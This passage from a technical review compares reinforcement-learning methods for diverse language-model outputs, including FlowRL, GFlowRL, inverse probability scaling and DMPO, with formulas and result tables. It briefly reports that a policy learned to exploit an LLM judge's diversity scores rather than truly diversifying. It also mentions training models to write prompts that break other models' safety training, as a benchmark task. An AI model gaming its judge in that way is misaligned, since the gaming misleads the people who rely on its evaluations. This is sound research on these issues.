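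Lowering α can stop training from losing an answer that the original model gave 1% of the time, but even a perfect fit to the filtered model would leave that answer 99 times rarer than the equally correct alternative. To make it common, a developer has to change the target distribution, as MARA does.

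## Sampling responses in proportion to their reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is trained to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. An object with twice the reward should appear twice as often, which is usually a much weaker preference for high rewards than exponential tilting gives. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced GFlowNets in 2021, and drug design was an early use because chemists want many different promising molecules to test. Researchers have since adapted the idea to language models, but their methods differ in what they make proportional to reward, and sometimes little of the proportionality remains.

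### Flow through partial answers

A GFlowNet builds an object in steps. Suppose a policy answers the question about the friend's rent in two words, and only three answers are possible: "lend half" with a reward of 6, "lend everything" with 2 and "refuse politely" with 4. The flow out of the starting point is the sum of these rewards, 12. The flow through a partial answer is the total reward of the answers still reachable from it, which is 8 after "lend" and 4 after "refuse".

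At each step, the policy samples the next word in proportion to the flow. It generates "lend" with probability 8/12 and then "half" with probability 6/8. Multiplying these gives the answer a probability of 6/12, which is its share of the total reward.

For long texts nobody can add up the rewards of every possible continuation, so a GFlowNet has to learn the flows. A condition called detailed balance must hold for each step from a state s to the next state s′:

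F(s) · P_F(s′|s) = F(s′) · P_B(s|s′)

F is the flow through a state, and P_F, the forward policy, is the probability of stepping from s to s′. P_B, the backward policy, is the probability that an object at s′ came from s. When several routes lead to the same object, the backward policy divides the object's reward among them. For example, a shopping list of ten items can be built in 3,628,800 different orders. If every order received the list's full reward, long lists would appear far too often.

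### The trajectory-balance loss

If one multiplies these conditions along a whole route, the intermediate flows cancel:

Z · (product of P_F along the route) = R(x) · (product of P_B along the route)

R(x) is the reward of the finished object x, and Z is the total flow. Malkin and colleagues turned this condition into the trajectory-balance loss in 2022.

For text the condition becomes simpler. A language model writes from left to right, so every partial response has exactly one predecessor, which is the same text without its last token. P_B is therefore always 1, and the product of the forward probabilities is the policy's probability of the response. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides:

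( log Z + log π(y) − log R(y) )²

If the loss is zero for every response, then π(y) = R(y)/Z. The probabilities add up to one, so Z must be the sum of all the rewards. We can therefore start training without knowing Z and treat log Z as one more parameter to adjust.

Suppose the policy gives each of the three short answers a probability of one third, and Z has its correct value of 12. Z · π(y) is then 4 for each answer. For "lend half", the difference of logarithms is log(4/6) = −0.41, so training raises its probability. For "lend everything", it is log(4/2) = +0.69, so training lowers its probability. For "refuse politely", it is log(4/4) = 0, so its probability is already correct.

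The condition has to hold for every response, including those the policy never produces. Suppose the policy always answers "lend half" and the learned Z has settled at 6. The loss on everything the policy samples is then zero, although the other two answers should have half the probability. Responses from another source would reveal the error, and trajectory balance can use them because its zero-loss condition doesn't depend on where a response came from. The methods described below still learn mainly from the policy's own samples.

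### Sampling hidden reasoning

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), by Edward Hu and colleagues (not the group behind DIVER), was the first major application to language models. It deals with texts that a model can score but can't easily sample.

Suppose a story opens with a friend asking for a month's rent and ends with the two friends having lunch together a year later, and the middle is missing. A language model can calculate the probability of any complete version, but it writes from left to right, so it can't simply draw a middle that suits the ending. The same difficulty arises with a question x, an answer y and unknown reasoning z between them. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the reasoning is

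p(z|x, y) = p(x, z, y) / Σ p(x, z′, y), summed over every possible reasoning z′

Computing the numerator takes one pass through the model, but the sum is infeasible to compute. If R(z) = p(x, z, y), though, a GFlowNet samples z with exactly this probability, and the sum is its Z. The inference is "amortised" because most of the computation happens once, during training, and each later sample takes only ordinary generation. The reward here is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. Sampling in proportion to it is useful because several lines of reasoning may lead to the same answer, and each should count according to how plausible it is.

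### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, brought trajectory balance to reinforcement learning for long mathematical and programming solutions. Their target probability for a response is

π_ref(y|x) · exp(b · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The coefficient b multiplies the reward, so a larger b makes the target distribution sharper. This coefficient is the inverse of the KL weight β in earlier sections, although papers on these methods also call it β. In GFlowNet terms, "reward" means the exponentiated score times the reference probability.

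Training works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt and a checker scores them. The method standardises the scores within the group, as GRPO does, to give r̂.
2. A small network estimates log Z(x) from the language model's internal representation of the prompt.
3. The method divides each log-probability by the length of the response, |y|. Without this step, sums over as many as 8,000 tokens made the gradients explode.
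4. Because the responses come from a slightly older copy of the policy, the method weights each one by w, the ratio of its current probability to its old one, within fixed limits.

The loss for each response is

w · ( log Z(x) + (1/|y|) · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − b · r̂ )²

Zhu and colleagues set b to 15, which gave higher average accuracy than 5, 10 or 30. Removing the weights w lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy in mathematics from 35.6% to 26.7%.

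The table shows average accuracy on six sets of math problems for two sizes of Qwen2.5. It also shows results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Training | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 32B | LiveCodeBench, one answer | LiveCodeBench, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 49.5 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | 35.1 | 54.5 |
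| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 52.3 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 56.3 |

The ten-point gain over GRPO in the paper's abstract is for the 32B model. The smaller model gained about three points. At both sizes, FlowRL did worse than GRPO on one of the six problem sets, the 2023 AMC competition.

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the diversity of 16 solutions to each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions on a scale from 1 to 5. A set scores 1 if at least 14 solutions take essentially the same approach, and 5 if it includes at least four strategies and no approach accounts for more than three solutions. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the next most varied method.

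This is weak evidence that FlowRL finds several good methods, because the judge rated wrong solutions along with correct ones. FlowRL's accuracy on these problems was at most 24%, so most of the solutions the judge read were wrong, and a policy can get a high score by failing in many ways. The paper's worked example compares the steps inside single solutions, so it can't show whether 16 solutions differ from one another. On a problem about boxes, the GRPO-trained model applied the same inequality three times within one failed solution, while the FlowRL-trained model assumed that two sides were equal, derived a cubic equation and solved it.

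### How much of FlowRL is distribution matching?

Zhu and colleagues present FlowRL as a shift from maximising rewards to matching their distribution. But they prove that, when responses are sampled from the current policy, trajectory balance has the same average gradient as the reverse KL to the target, up to a constant factor. When the target includes the reference model's probability, minimising this KL is equivalent to optimising the ordinary KL-regularised objective. If the reference model prefers one of two equally good answers 9:1, FlowRL's ideal target keeps that ratio.

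The target is also extremely sharp. In a group where half the responses are correct, r̂ is +1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones. With b = 15, the target makes a correct response exp(30) ≈ 10¹³ times as likely as a wrong one with the same reference probability.

Dividing by length sharpens the target further. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every response has L tokens, the division is equivalent to multiplying b by L. For 1,000-token solutions, the exponent becomes 30,000. The ideal target is therefore practically the filtered model (that is, the reference model restricted to correct answers), and the size of the reward hardly matters.

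When lengths vary, the division also favours some correct answers over others. Liu and colleagues call this distortion mild because solutions to the same reasoning problem tend to have similar lengths, but it can be large when they don't. Suppose the reference model has two correct solutions to a problem, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 2,000, and produces each 0.5% of the time. All its other answers are wrong. If the probability of a wrong answer falls to zero, the zero-loss condition gives the longer solution 93% of the probability and the shorter one 7%.

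A look at the update raises a further doubt about where FlowRL's gains come from. Apart from the weight w and a constant, each response's log-probability moves in proportion to

15 · r̂ − log Z(x) − (1/|y|) · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

Here r̂ is the GRPO advantage. If training has raised the probability of each token in a response by an average of 5%, the last term is about 0.05, which is about 1/300 of the reward term when r̂ is 1. The update is then close to GRPO's, but with different weights and clipping and a weak pull towards the reference model. This pull can add up over a long run, but the experiments don't establish that it caused the higher accuracy.

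### GFlowRL: replacing the learned Z

Liu and colleagues argue that the network for log Z(x) is not worth using. It starts from random values and has only a few hundred updates to learn a difficult quantity, while the policy starts from a well-trained model. They found that the size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps in the published log of one FlowRL run, whereas it never exceeded 6.2 with GRPO.

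They then replaced the network's output with random numbers with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The 7B model's average accuracy was 36.2% with the random numbers and 35.6% with the learned network.

This is to be expected because, for samples from the current policy, adding the same number to the bracket for every response to a prompt leaves the average update unchanged. The increases and decreases in log-probability cancel, though only approximately because of the division by length. Z then serves as a baseline, like the group average in GRPO, and noise of about 1 is small next to reward terms of about 15. So the result shows that the network was unnecessary, but not that FlowRL had the wrong target.

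With the 32B model, however, random numbers did worse than the network, at 44.7% compared with 48.4%. A 7B version with a constant log Z reached only 25.3%, barely above the untrained model, which is hard to reconcile with the success of random numbers.

GFlowRL estimates log Z from the rollouts themselves. If the policy matched the target, the quantity

b · r(x, y) − log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

would equal log Z for every response. GFlowRL averages it over the group and treats the result as a constant. The method therefore needs no extra network, and its training pipeline is nearly the same as GRPO's.

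The published GFlowRL formulas are flawed because the loss divides log-probabilities by length but the estimate of log Z does not. When responses have equal length, the loss and the estimate can agree exactly only if the policy is still identical to the reference model. The proof that GFlowRL has the right target covers the version without the division.

GFlowRL also clips each response's flow gap, the amount by which the response violates the balance condition, so that no single response can dominate an update. The printed formula allows larger decreases in probability than increases, although Liu and colleagues say the opposite. Under-sampled correct answers have negative gaps, and the formula sets a tighter limit on negative gaps.

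The table gives average accuracy in mathematics. The two Qwen3 models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token (22 billion out of 235 billion in the larger).

| Model | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.5 | 75.8 | did not converge | 78.3 |
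| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.3 | 82.4 | did not converge | 83.4 |

The largest model was trained for only 30 steps with GFlowRL, compared with 100 with GRPO. FlowRL also failed to converge on the task of writing prompts that break other models' safety training, where rewards are sparse and noisy. GFlowRL beat the best earlier method on this task by 2.4 and 4.5 points on two benchmarks. There is therefore a good case that GFlowRL is more stable.

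GFlowRL's lead in accuracy is harder to interpret. The Qwen2.5 figures for GRPO and FlowRL come from Zhu and colleagues' published runs, which used eight rollouts per prompt. For GFlowRL, Liu and colleagues list 16 rollouts, a penalty for overlong responses and a filter that selects groups by accuracy. Without clipping, GFlowRL's score on the 7B model fell to 37.0%, only 1.4 points above FlowRL's. Most of the lead therefore seems to depend on clipping rather than on the new estimate of Z.

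A GPT judge gave GRPO 1.21, FlowRL 2.64 and GFlowRL 3.93 on the same five-point diversity scale. These scores again cover both correct and wrong solutions, and the 7B GFlowRL model solved only 17% of the 2024 AIME problems and 10% of the 2025 problems.

### Inverse probability scaling

FlowRL and GFlowRL make the probability of a response proportional to an exponentiated reward times a reference probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* aims to make the probability of each outcome, such as a final answer, proportional to the reward itself. Its remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome.

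Taken literally, this objective can't teach the policy anything. If outcome o has probability p(o) and reward r(o), the average scaled reward is

Σ p(o) · r(o)/p(o) = Σ r(o)

This sum is the same for every policy that gives each outcome some probability. The method works because it computes the weight 1/p(o) from the current policy and then holds it fixed when taking the gradient. With a softmax over outcomes, the score of outcome i then changes at the rate

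r(i) − p(i) · Σ r(o)

The rate is zero when p(i) = r(i)/Σ r(o), which is exact proportionality.

Suppose two outcomes both have a reward of 1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The common outcome's score changes at a rate of 1 − 0.9 · 2 = −0.8 and the rare one's at 1 − 0.1 · 2 = +0.8, so the policy moves towards an even split. Ordinary policy gradients would not change either probability, since both rewards equal the average.

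For the three kinds of rent advice with qualities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, inverse probability scaling settles at probabilities of 36%, 36% and 27%, a little flatter than DARLING's 40%, 40% and 20%. Unlike DARLING, it never removes an outcome with a positive reward. This becomes a problem when many outcomes have low rewards. If one good answer has a reward of 1 and 100 poor ones have rewards of 0.05 each, the good answer gets only 17% of the probability.

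The paper also claims that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, even when rewards are equal. Its equation does not support the claim for equal rewards, because the ratios do not change when every outcome has the same reward. Any drift in that case comes from sampling noise.

IPS-GRPO, the practical version, estimates an outcome's probability as its share of the group. If seven of eight correct rollouts give one outcome and the eighth gives another, the scaled rewards are 8/7 for each of the seven and 8 for the other. Each outcome's rewards add up to 8, however often it occurred, but an outcome missing from the group still gets nothing. The method sets a minimum ε for the estimated probability so that a single rare outcome doesn't receive an enormous reward, and then runs GRPO as usual.

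HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers, provides a direct test because researchers can list all the answers. In one task, the model proposes causal graphs that fit experimental data. In another, it proposes arrangements of blocks that fit a view from above, and in the third, logical rules that fit observed traits. The table shows the percentage of all valid answers that appeared in each trained model's samples.

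| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Block arrangements | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Logical rules | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These are large differences on an exact measure, and better evidence of variety than a judge's score. But the size of the advantage depends on tuning. On causal graphs, 43.9% is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and ε. The other 14 ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, so even the worst was slightly above GRPO.

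FlowRL's poor results are consistent with its target, which preserves the reference model's imbalances. The target doesn't explain FlowRL's failure in a second experiment, on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded, symmetrically placed peaks. GRPO and FlowRL both put most of their probability on a single peak, while IPS-GRPO recovered all four. Perfect training on FlowRL's target should also have covered the four peaks equally, so its training must have missed the optimum. FlowRL failed in the opposite way in Liu and colleagues' test with three clusters in 100 dimensions. After 500 steps, its samples were still spread almost uniformly, while GRPO's had gathered in one cluster.

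IPS-GRPO also generated more unique molecules than REINVENT. In the more restrictive of two drug-design settings, it found 1,478 above the lower quality threshold, while REINVENT found one. As with MARA, the count of unique molecules doesn't measure how many different kinds the method found.

Inverse probability scaling works only when outcomes recur among the sampled responses. In free text, eight responses are almost always eight different strings. Each then has an estimated probability of 1/8, so the method multiplies every reward by 8, and GRPO's standardisation cancels the change. To use the method for advice or stories, developers would have to decide which responses count as the same outcome.

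### Does DMPO replace reverse KL?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, object that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL and so remains prone to losing modes. (They are not the groups behind DARLING and DPH-RL.) Their method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), tries to approximate forward KL within each group of rollouts:

1. Each response in the group gets a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is its reward and α is a temperature, set to around 1.
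2. Each response also gets a policy share, proportional to the exponential of its average log-probability per token.
3. The distribution-matching loss is the average squared difference between the two shares. Li and colleagues chose this over the KL divergence because its gradients stay bounded.
4. Training minimises this loss, multiplied by a weight, plus the ordinary GRPO loss.

DMPO was tested on ten hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. Valid answers to these problems are fairly easy to find, but good ones are much harder, so a policy that settles on its first valid method should score poorly on quality. The quality ratio compares the quality of a valid answer with that of a standard solver's answer and counts invalid answers as zero. When the problems included images, the ratio was 43.1% with DMPO, 38.4% with GRPO and 38.9% with FlowRL. On a text-only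 version, it was 43.9% with DMPO and 40.1% with GRPO. Average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems was 44.5% with DMPO, 42.5% with GRPO and 40.2% with FlowRL.

The objection to FlowRL is correct but incomplete. Zhu and colleagues say they use reverse KL because they can sample only from the policy, but DMPO's groups also come from the policy. An answer with a probability of 2% is missing from 85% of groups of eight, and the target for those groups gives it no weight. True forward KL would still give it weight.

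DMPO also does not correct for how often an answer appears in the group. If seven responses recommend lending and one recommends a grant, all with the same reward, each response has a target share of one eighth. Lending then gets seven eighths of the target only because the policy already prefers it. The importance weights of the distributional policy gradient would correct for this.

The policy shares are also much more even than the policy's actual probabilities. Suppose two responses of 200 tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.3 and −0.5 per token. In a group of two, their policy shares are 55% and 45%, although the policy is exp(40) times (more than 10¹⁷ times) as likely to write the first. These shares match the target exactly if α is 1 and the first response's reward is 0.2 higher. Li and colleagues claim that a perfect match makes the policy proportional to exp(r/α), but this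 does not hold when the log-probabilities are divided by length. As the example shows, a policy can match every group's target and still almost never write the second response.

DMPO's zero-loss condition closely resembles FlowRL's. Both require the average log-probability per token to follow the reward, up to a constant. The main differences are that FlowRL measures this log-probability relative to the reference model, which DMPO's matching term omits, and that DMPO adds its matching term to GRPO instead of replacing GRPO.

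The ablations suggest that combining the two losses matters. On the problems with images, the distribution-matching loss alone had a quality ratio of 38.5%, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%, and only the two losses together reached 43.1%. (The ablation table gives 43.9% for the full method, which is its score on the text-only benchmark.) If reverse KL were the main obstacle, a loss that replaced it would probably help by itself.

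Quality ratios are also only indirect evidence of variety, since a policy can raise them by finding one better method. The main results include no count of distinct solutions, and the DMPO-trained model had lower entropy than the GRPO-trained one. Li and colleagues interpret this as "structured diversity", but a policy that concentrated on a single good method would also have lower entropy.

### Proportional over wordings, answers or meanings?

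Trajectory balance for text treats each string as a separate object, so, like MARA, it can favour a meaning merely because there are more ways to word it.

Suppose a response advising "lend it, with a written date" has ten places where any of three phrases would do, so it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 wordings. A shorter response advising "pay the landlord directly" has six such places, so it has 3⁶ = 729 wordings. If every wording has a reward of 1, sampling strings in proportion to reward makes the first piece of advice 81 times as likely as the second. Even if the first were much worse advice, with a reward of 0.2 per wording, it would still get 94% of the probability.

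The table compares three targets when both pieces of advice have a reward of 1 and the reference model prefers lending 9:1.

| What determines the probabilities | Lend it | Pay the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of each wording | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Reward of each wording, times its reference probability | 90% | 10% |
| Reward of each meaning | 50% | 50% |

The second row corresponds to the target of FlowRL and GFlowRL before the division by length. Multiplying by the reference probability removes the direct effect of the number of wordings. If a new synonym splits one wording into two, each has half the reference probability and the total stays the same. But the target then inherits the reference model's preference between the two pieces of advice, even if that preference is unrelated to quality.

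Inverse probability scaling (IPS) produces the third row if the outcomes are meanings. In a small grid experiment that illustrates the difference, two outcomes had the same reward, but 35 routes led to one and only seven to the other. GRPO produced the first almost every time, while IPS-GRPO kept both at similar frequencies, though it still used only a few of the routes to each. A language model that behaved like IPS-GRPO here would give two kinds of advice, but each in much the same words every time, which most users would accept.

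Final answers are easier to count than meanings, but they suit only some questions. A city's name is a reasonable outcome when someone asks for a city to visit. But if a mathematics problem has one correct answer, all correct solutions belong to the same outcome, so inverse probability scaling does not stop algebraic solutions from crowding out geometric ones.

GFlowNets already contain a way to handle meanings, because a meaning with many wordings resembles a shopping list with many orders. One could treat the meaning m as the finished object and each wording y as a route to it. The balance condition would then be

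Z · π(y) = R(m) · P_B(y|m)

where P_B(y|m) divides the meaning's reward among its wordings. These shares add up to one, so the total probability of the meaning is R(m)/Z, however many wordings it has. A natural choice is to divide the reward in the reference model's proportions, with P_B(y|m) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(m), so that fluent wordings remain more common than awkward ones.

Estimating π_ref(m), the reference model's total probability for a meaning, is difficult. Developers could draw responses from the reference model and sort them by meaning with a classifier. A hundred draws would contain about ten examples of a meaning with a probability of 10%, but there is about a 90% chance that they would contain no examples of a meaning with a probability of 0.1%. The classifier's mistakes would also change the target. If the classifier split one kind of advice into two groups, that advice would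 get twice its proper reward.

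## What variety costs in reward, accuracy and computation

A policy that always gives its highest-scoring response earns the highest possible average reward. A target distribution that also gives probability to lower-scoring responses earns less. The difference is the price of coverage:

price = r_max − E[r(y)] = Σ p(y) · (r_max − r(y))

where r_max is the reward of the best available response and p(y) is the probability of response y under the target. Each response adds its probability times the amount by which it falls short of the best.

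### Fifty responses, five targets

Suppose a prompt has 50 possible responses, of which one has a reward of 1.0, four have 0.9 and 45 have 0.5. The table compares several target distributions over these responses. The effective number of responses is the exponential of the distribution's entropy. The row for exponential tilting assumes that the reference model gives all 50 responses equal probability. The row for DARLING uses its resting point and assumes that all 50 differ in meaning.

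| Target | Share of the best | Share of the four | Share of the 45 | Average reward | Price | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to reward | 4% | 13% | 83% | 0.57 | 0.43 | 49 |
| Proportional to reward¹⁰ | 41% | 57% | 2% | 0.93 | 0.07 | 5.0 |
| Equal shares for the five best | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 5.0 |
| DARLING | 27% | 73% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.07 | 4.9 |
| Exponential tilting, β = 0.04 | 75% | 25% | 0.01% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2.5 |

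Sampling in proportion to reward, the goal of inverse probability scaling, greatly lowers the average reward here because there are so many mediocre responses. Each is half as likely as the best response, but together they take 83% of the probability. Raising the reward to the tenth power makes each about a thousand times less likely than the best. Most of the remaining loss in reward then comes from sampling among the four good responses, and a user would accept that loss for the variety.

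The right sharpness depends on how many mediocre responses there are. With 4,500 of them instead of 45, the tenth-power target has an average reward of only 0.66. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a power that works for 50 short answers may fail badly for paragraphs. Multiplying by the reference model's probability removes the effect of the number of responses, as it does for the number of wordings.

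When a checker gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, spreading probability among the correct answers does not reduce the expected reward. Any loss of accuracy comes from wrong answers that still have probability in the target distribution or that training fails to remove.

The loss in reward is also smaller for a user who reads several responses and keeps the best. With ten samples, the best one has an average reward of 0.87 under the proportional target and more than 0.999 under the tenth-power target. Repeating the top response would still score 1.0. Coverage therefore can't beat repetition on reward alone, so its benefit has to come from something the reward doesn't measure, such as a minority's preference for a different answer.

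### How quality and variety can rise together

Li and colleagues conclude that DARLING optimises quality and diversity jointly, and several later papers also report gains in both. These gains are consistent with the formula, which compares a target with the best available response, because the papers compare trained policies, which usually fall short of the best. If GRPO has converged on one of the responses worth 0.9, a policy that finds the best response and matches the tenth-power target will score 0.93 and be more varied.

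Variety and accuracy can rise together through exploration. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) train models on problems with several correct solutions, using a checker that identifies which solution the model found. Their method, Re:Max, stores one example of each correct solution the first time it appears and keeps training on all the stored examples equally, without changing the reward. Across three model sizes, Re:Max raised both accuracy and the chance that two correct answers would differ. It also increased the share of rollout groups that contained both right and wrong answers, the only groups from which the underlying algorithm learns.

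The baseline may also be weak. Most of DARLING's lead in creative writing disappeared when GRPO, like DARLING, stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Replication by a different group can help detect a weak baseline. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) retrained DQO and two versions of DIVER and compared them with GRPO. They used GPT-5.2 to sort correct solutions by mathematical approach. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B, and the last column gives the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions.

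| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 | Approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 66.5 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 37.1 | 71.7 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 31.9 | 66.2 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, word overlap | 38.4 | 72.2 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, distinct equations | 39.4 | 71.1 | 1.57 |

DQO lost five points of accuracy without increasing the variety of approaches. DIVER gained accuracy while using fewer approaches than GRPO, so variety in the finished model can't explain the gain, although exploration during training could. With a 3-billion-parameter model, DQO and the equation version of DIVER covered slightly more approaches than GRPO, so the result depends on the model.

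The judge may also give higher scores to unusual answers. When Lee and colleagues used a language model's judgement of diversity as the reward, the policy learned to exploit the judge's scoring instead of broadening its approaches. Their judge scored diversity, but a judge of creative writing could similarly reward novelty rather than quality.

Some measures of variety rise with accuracy even when the mix of correct solutions stays the same. Suppose two policies both split their correct answers 90:10 between two solutions, but one is right 20% of the time and the other 80%. Eight samples from the first contain an average of 0.94 distinct correct solutions, and eight from the second contain 1.49. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore measure the probability that two correct answers differ, which is 18% for both policies.

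### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could train three policies on the same data with the same total computation:

1. GRPO, with as many tuning runs as the diversity method received.
2. GRPO with a diversity reward throughout.
3. GRPO with a diversity reward for the first half of training and a quality reward alone for the second half.

A checker would score the answers where possible. People who don't know which policy wrote each answer would rate the rest, as would a judge model not used in training. If the gain comes from tuning, the first policy will match the second. If it comes from exploration, the third should keep its quality gain even as its variety falls. If only the judge model's scores improve, the likely cause is a bias toward novelty. The researcher could test for this bias by giving the judge pairs of answers that people rate as equally good, one common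 and one rare.

*EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) reports an ablation that resembles this comparison. Before training, the method uses the original model to search for correct database queries with different structures and stores them in an archive. It then combines GRPO with supervised training on the archive, weighted at 5%. The table shows results on BIRD for Qwen3.5-4B-Base.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 | Distinct correct strategies in 128 samples |
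|---|---|---|---|
| Archive throughout GRPO | 52.5 | 74.8 | 9.1 |
| Randomly sampled archive throughout GRPO | 51.7 | 75.6 | 7.4 |
| Archive first, then GRPO alone | 56.9 | 68.5 | 3.0 |

The policy that stopped training on the archive was 4.4 points more accurate on a single attempt, but had lost two-thirds of the strategies. This looks like a trade-off between diversity and reliability on the data the model was trained for, although Moussa and colleagues conclude that post-training need not involve one. Their conclusion fits the results on other data better. On Spider, the full method's pass@1 was 78.6%, while no other trained model exceeded 76.2%. On a set of mathematics problems, it scored 35.5%, compared with 28.3% for the original model, and three of the four baselines scored below the original. Accepting lower training accuracy may therefore improve performance on other data.

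### What KL penalties cost

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), who weren't promoting a diversity reward, studied KL penalties in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They treated planning as finding a path through a network. In their main experiments, a one-layer transformer had to find paths between pairs of points in a 100-point network. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100% accuracy in training, but the variety of its paths kept falling afterwards until it produced only one for each pair.

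With a penalty of strength λ, they prove that the probability of a possible next step k settles at either zero or a value proportional to

q_base(k) · exp(p(k)/λ)

where q_base is the original model's probability and p(k) is the probability that the step belongs to a valid path. This resembles exponential tilting at the level of single steps. A stronger penalty kept more distinct correct paths but lowered training accuracy, because it also protects steps that lead nowhere. Such errors add up: with a 1% chance of a bad step, a ten-step path is valid only about 90% of the time.

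The same paper suggests that the loss of accuracy comes from the KL penalty rather than from variety itself. Q-learning, an older method that trains the model's scores to predict future reward, preserved variety at comparable training accuracy. The scores converge to 1 for valid next steps and to 0 or −1 for all others, so sampling at a low temperature can spread probability among the valid steps and almost exclude the rest. But the method needed a reward for each step, and accuracy fell almost to zero when only the finished path was rewarded.

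In mathematics, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL. Its method, FRPO, adjusts each token's advantage by the KL penalty for that token and everything after it, since an early token affects what the model writes later. In one version tested on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, average pass@16 over six test sets was 52.4% with reverse KL and 47.8% with forward KL, although forward KL did better on one of the sets. Subtracting a rough baseline from the penalty narrowed the gap, with reverse KL at 47.9% and forward KL at 46.4%.

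This seems to conflict with the view that forward KL is better for coverage, because pass@16 rises with coverage of correct answers. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful in mathematics. On hard problems, most of the original model's answers are wrong, so staying close to its whole distribution preserves many errors. DPH-RL avoids this by applying forward KL only to stored correct answers. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows that one KL direction always involves a smaller trade-off.

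Yao and colleagues also tested GRPO with and without an ordinary KL penalty. The table gives average pass@16 over the six sets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, no KL | GRPO, KL penalty | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 36.2 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.5 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 55.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

The ordinary KL penalty raised the 4B model's score by nine points but lowered the score of the largest and strongest model by three. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' argument that KL penalties help capable models and limit weak ones. With differences this large, the choice of baseline could easily create or hide a diversity method's advantage.

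Where developers apply the KL penalty also matters. With a checker that awards 1 or 0, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the reward's gradient by 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the policy's success rate on the prompt. This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%. If developers subtract the KL penalty from the reward before this division, the penalty is therefore roughly five times as strong at 99% as at 50%. This version collapsed at all three model sizes. A diversity bonus added to the reward is divided in the same way, so its strength may also vary from prompt to prompt.

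Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, raised GRPO's KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.04. The larger value delayed training collapse, a breakdown in accuracy during a long run, but gave substantially lower accuracy. The experiment didn't count distinct solutions, so it doesn't show whether the larger penalty preserved variety. They ran it to show that a KL penalty couldn't match their own method, which trains on many prompt templates. Still, the result agrees with the planning result that a strong pull towards the original model can limit what training achieves.

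### The work added to each training step

DARLING's classifier compares every pair of responses, so a group of n needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 28 for a group of eight, 120 for 16 and 2,016 for 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*. Each comparison requires reading two full responses, so if the responses have similar lengths, the classifier reads n − 1 tokens for every token the policy writes. This ratio grows with the group size, although reading is much faster than writing because a network can process a whole text at once, and the classifier can be small.

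*NoveltyBench* clusters responses by comparing each new one with a single member of each existing cluster. Sorting eight responses into three clusters this way takes at most 18 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

With embeddings, a network processes each response only once, so its computation grows in proportion to n. The calculations on the embeddings still involve every pair, but they take far less computation. A network with a billion parameters needs about two trillion operations to process a 1,000-token response, while the determinant of an 8 × 8 table needs a few hundred. Using a large language model as the judge requires extra inference for each response, as d'Aliberti and colleagues point out. Their benchmark avoids this because its checker both identifies and checks the solution.

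Other methods need stored samples. Re:Max generates no additional rollouts, but it may train on up to 16 stored solutions for each prompt along with 16 new ones, which can double the number of responses in the update. *EliteReplay* does extra work before training, when the original model writes candidate queries and a second language model labels their approaches. The randomly sampled archive used for comparison had the same generation budget, so the search accounts for the rise from 7.4 to 9.1 strategies. For 10,000 prompts, DPH-RL's initial sampling produces 80,000 answers, but the method then avoids running a reference model.

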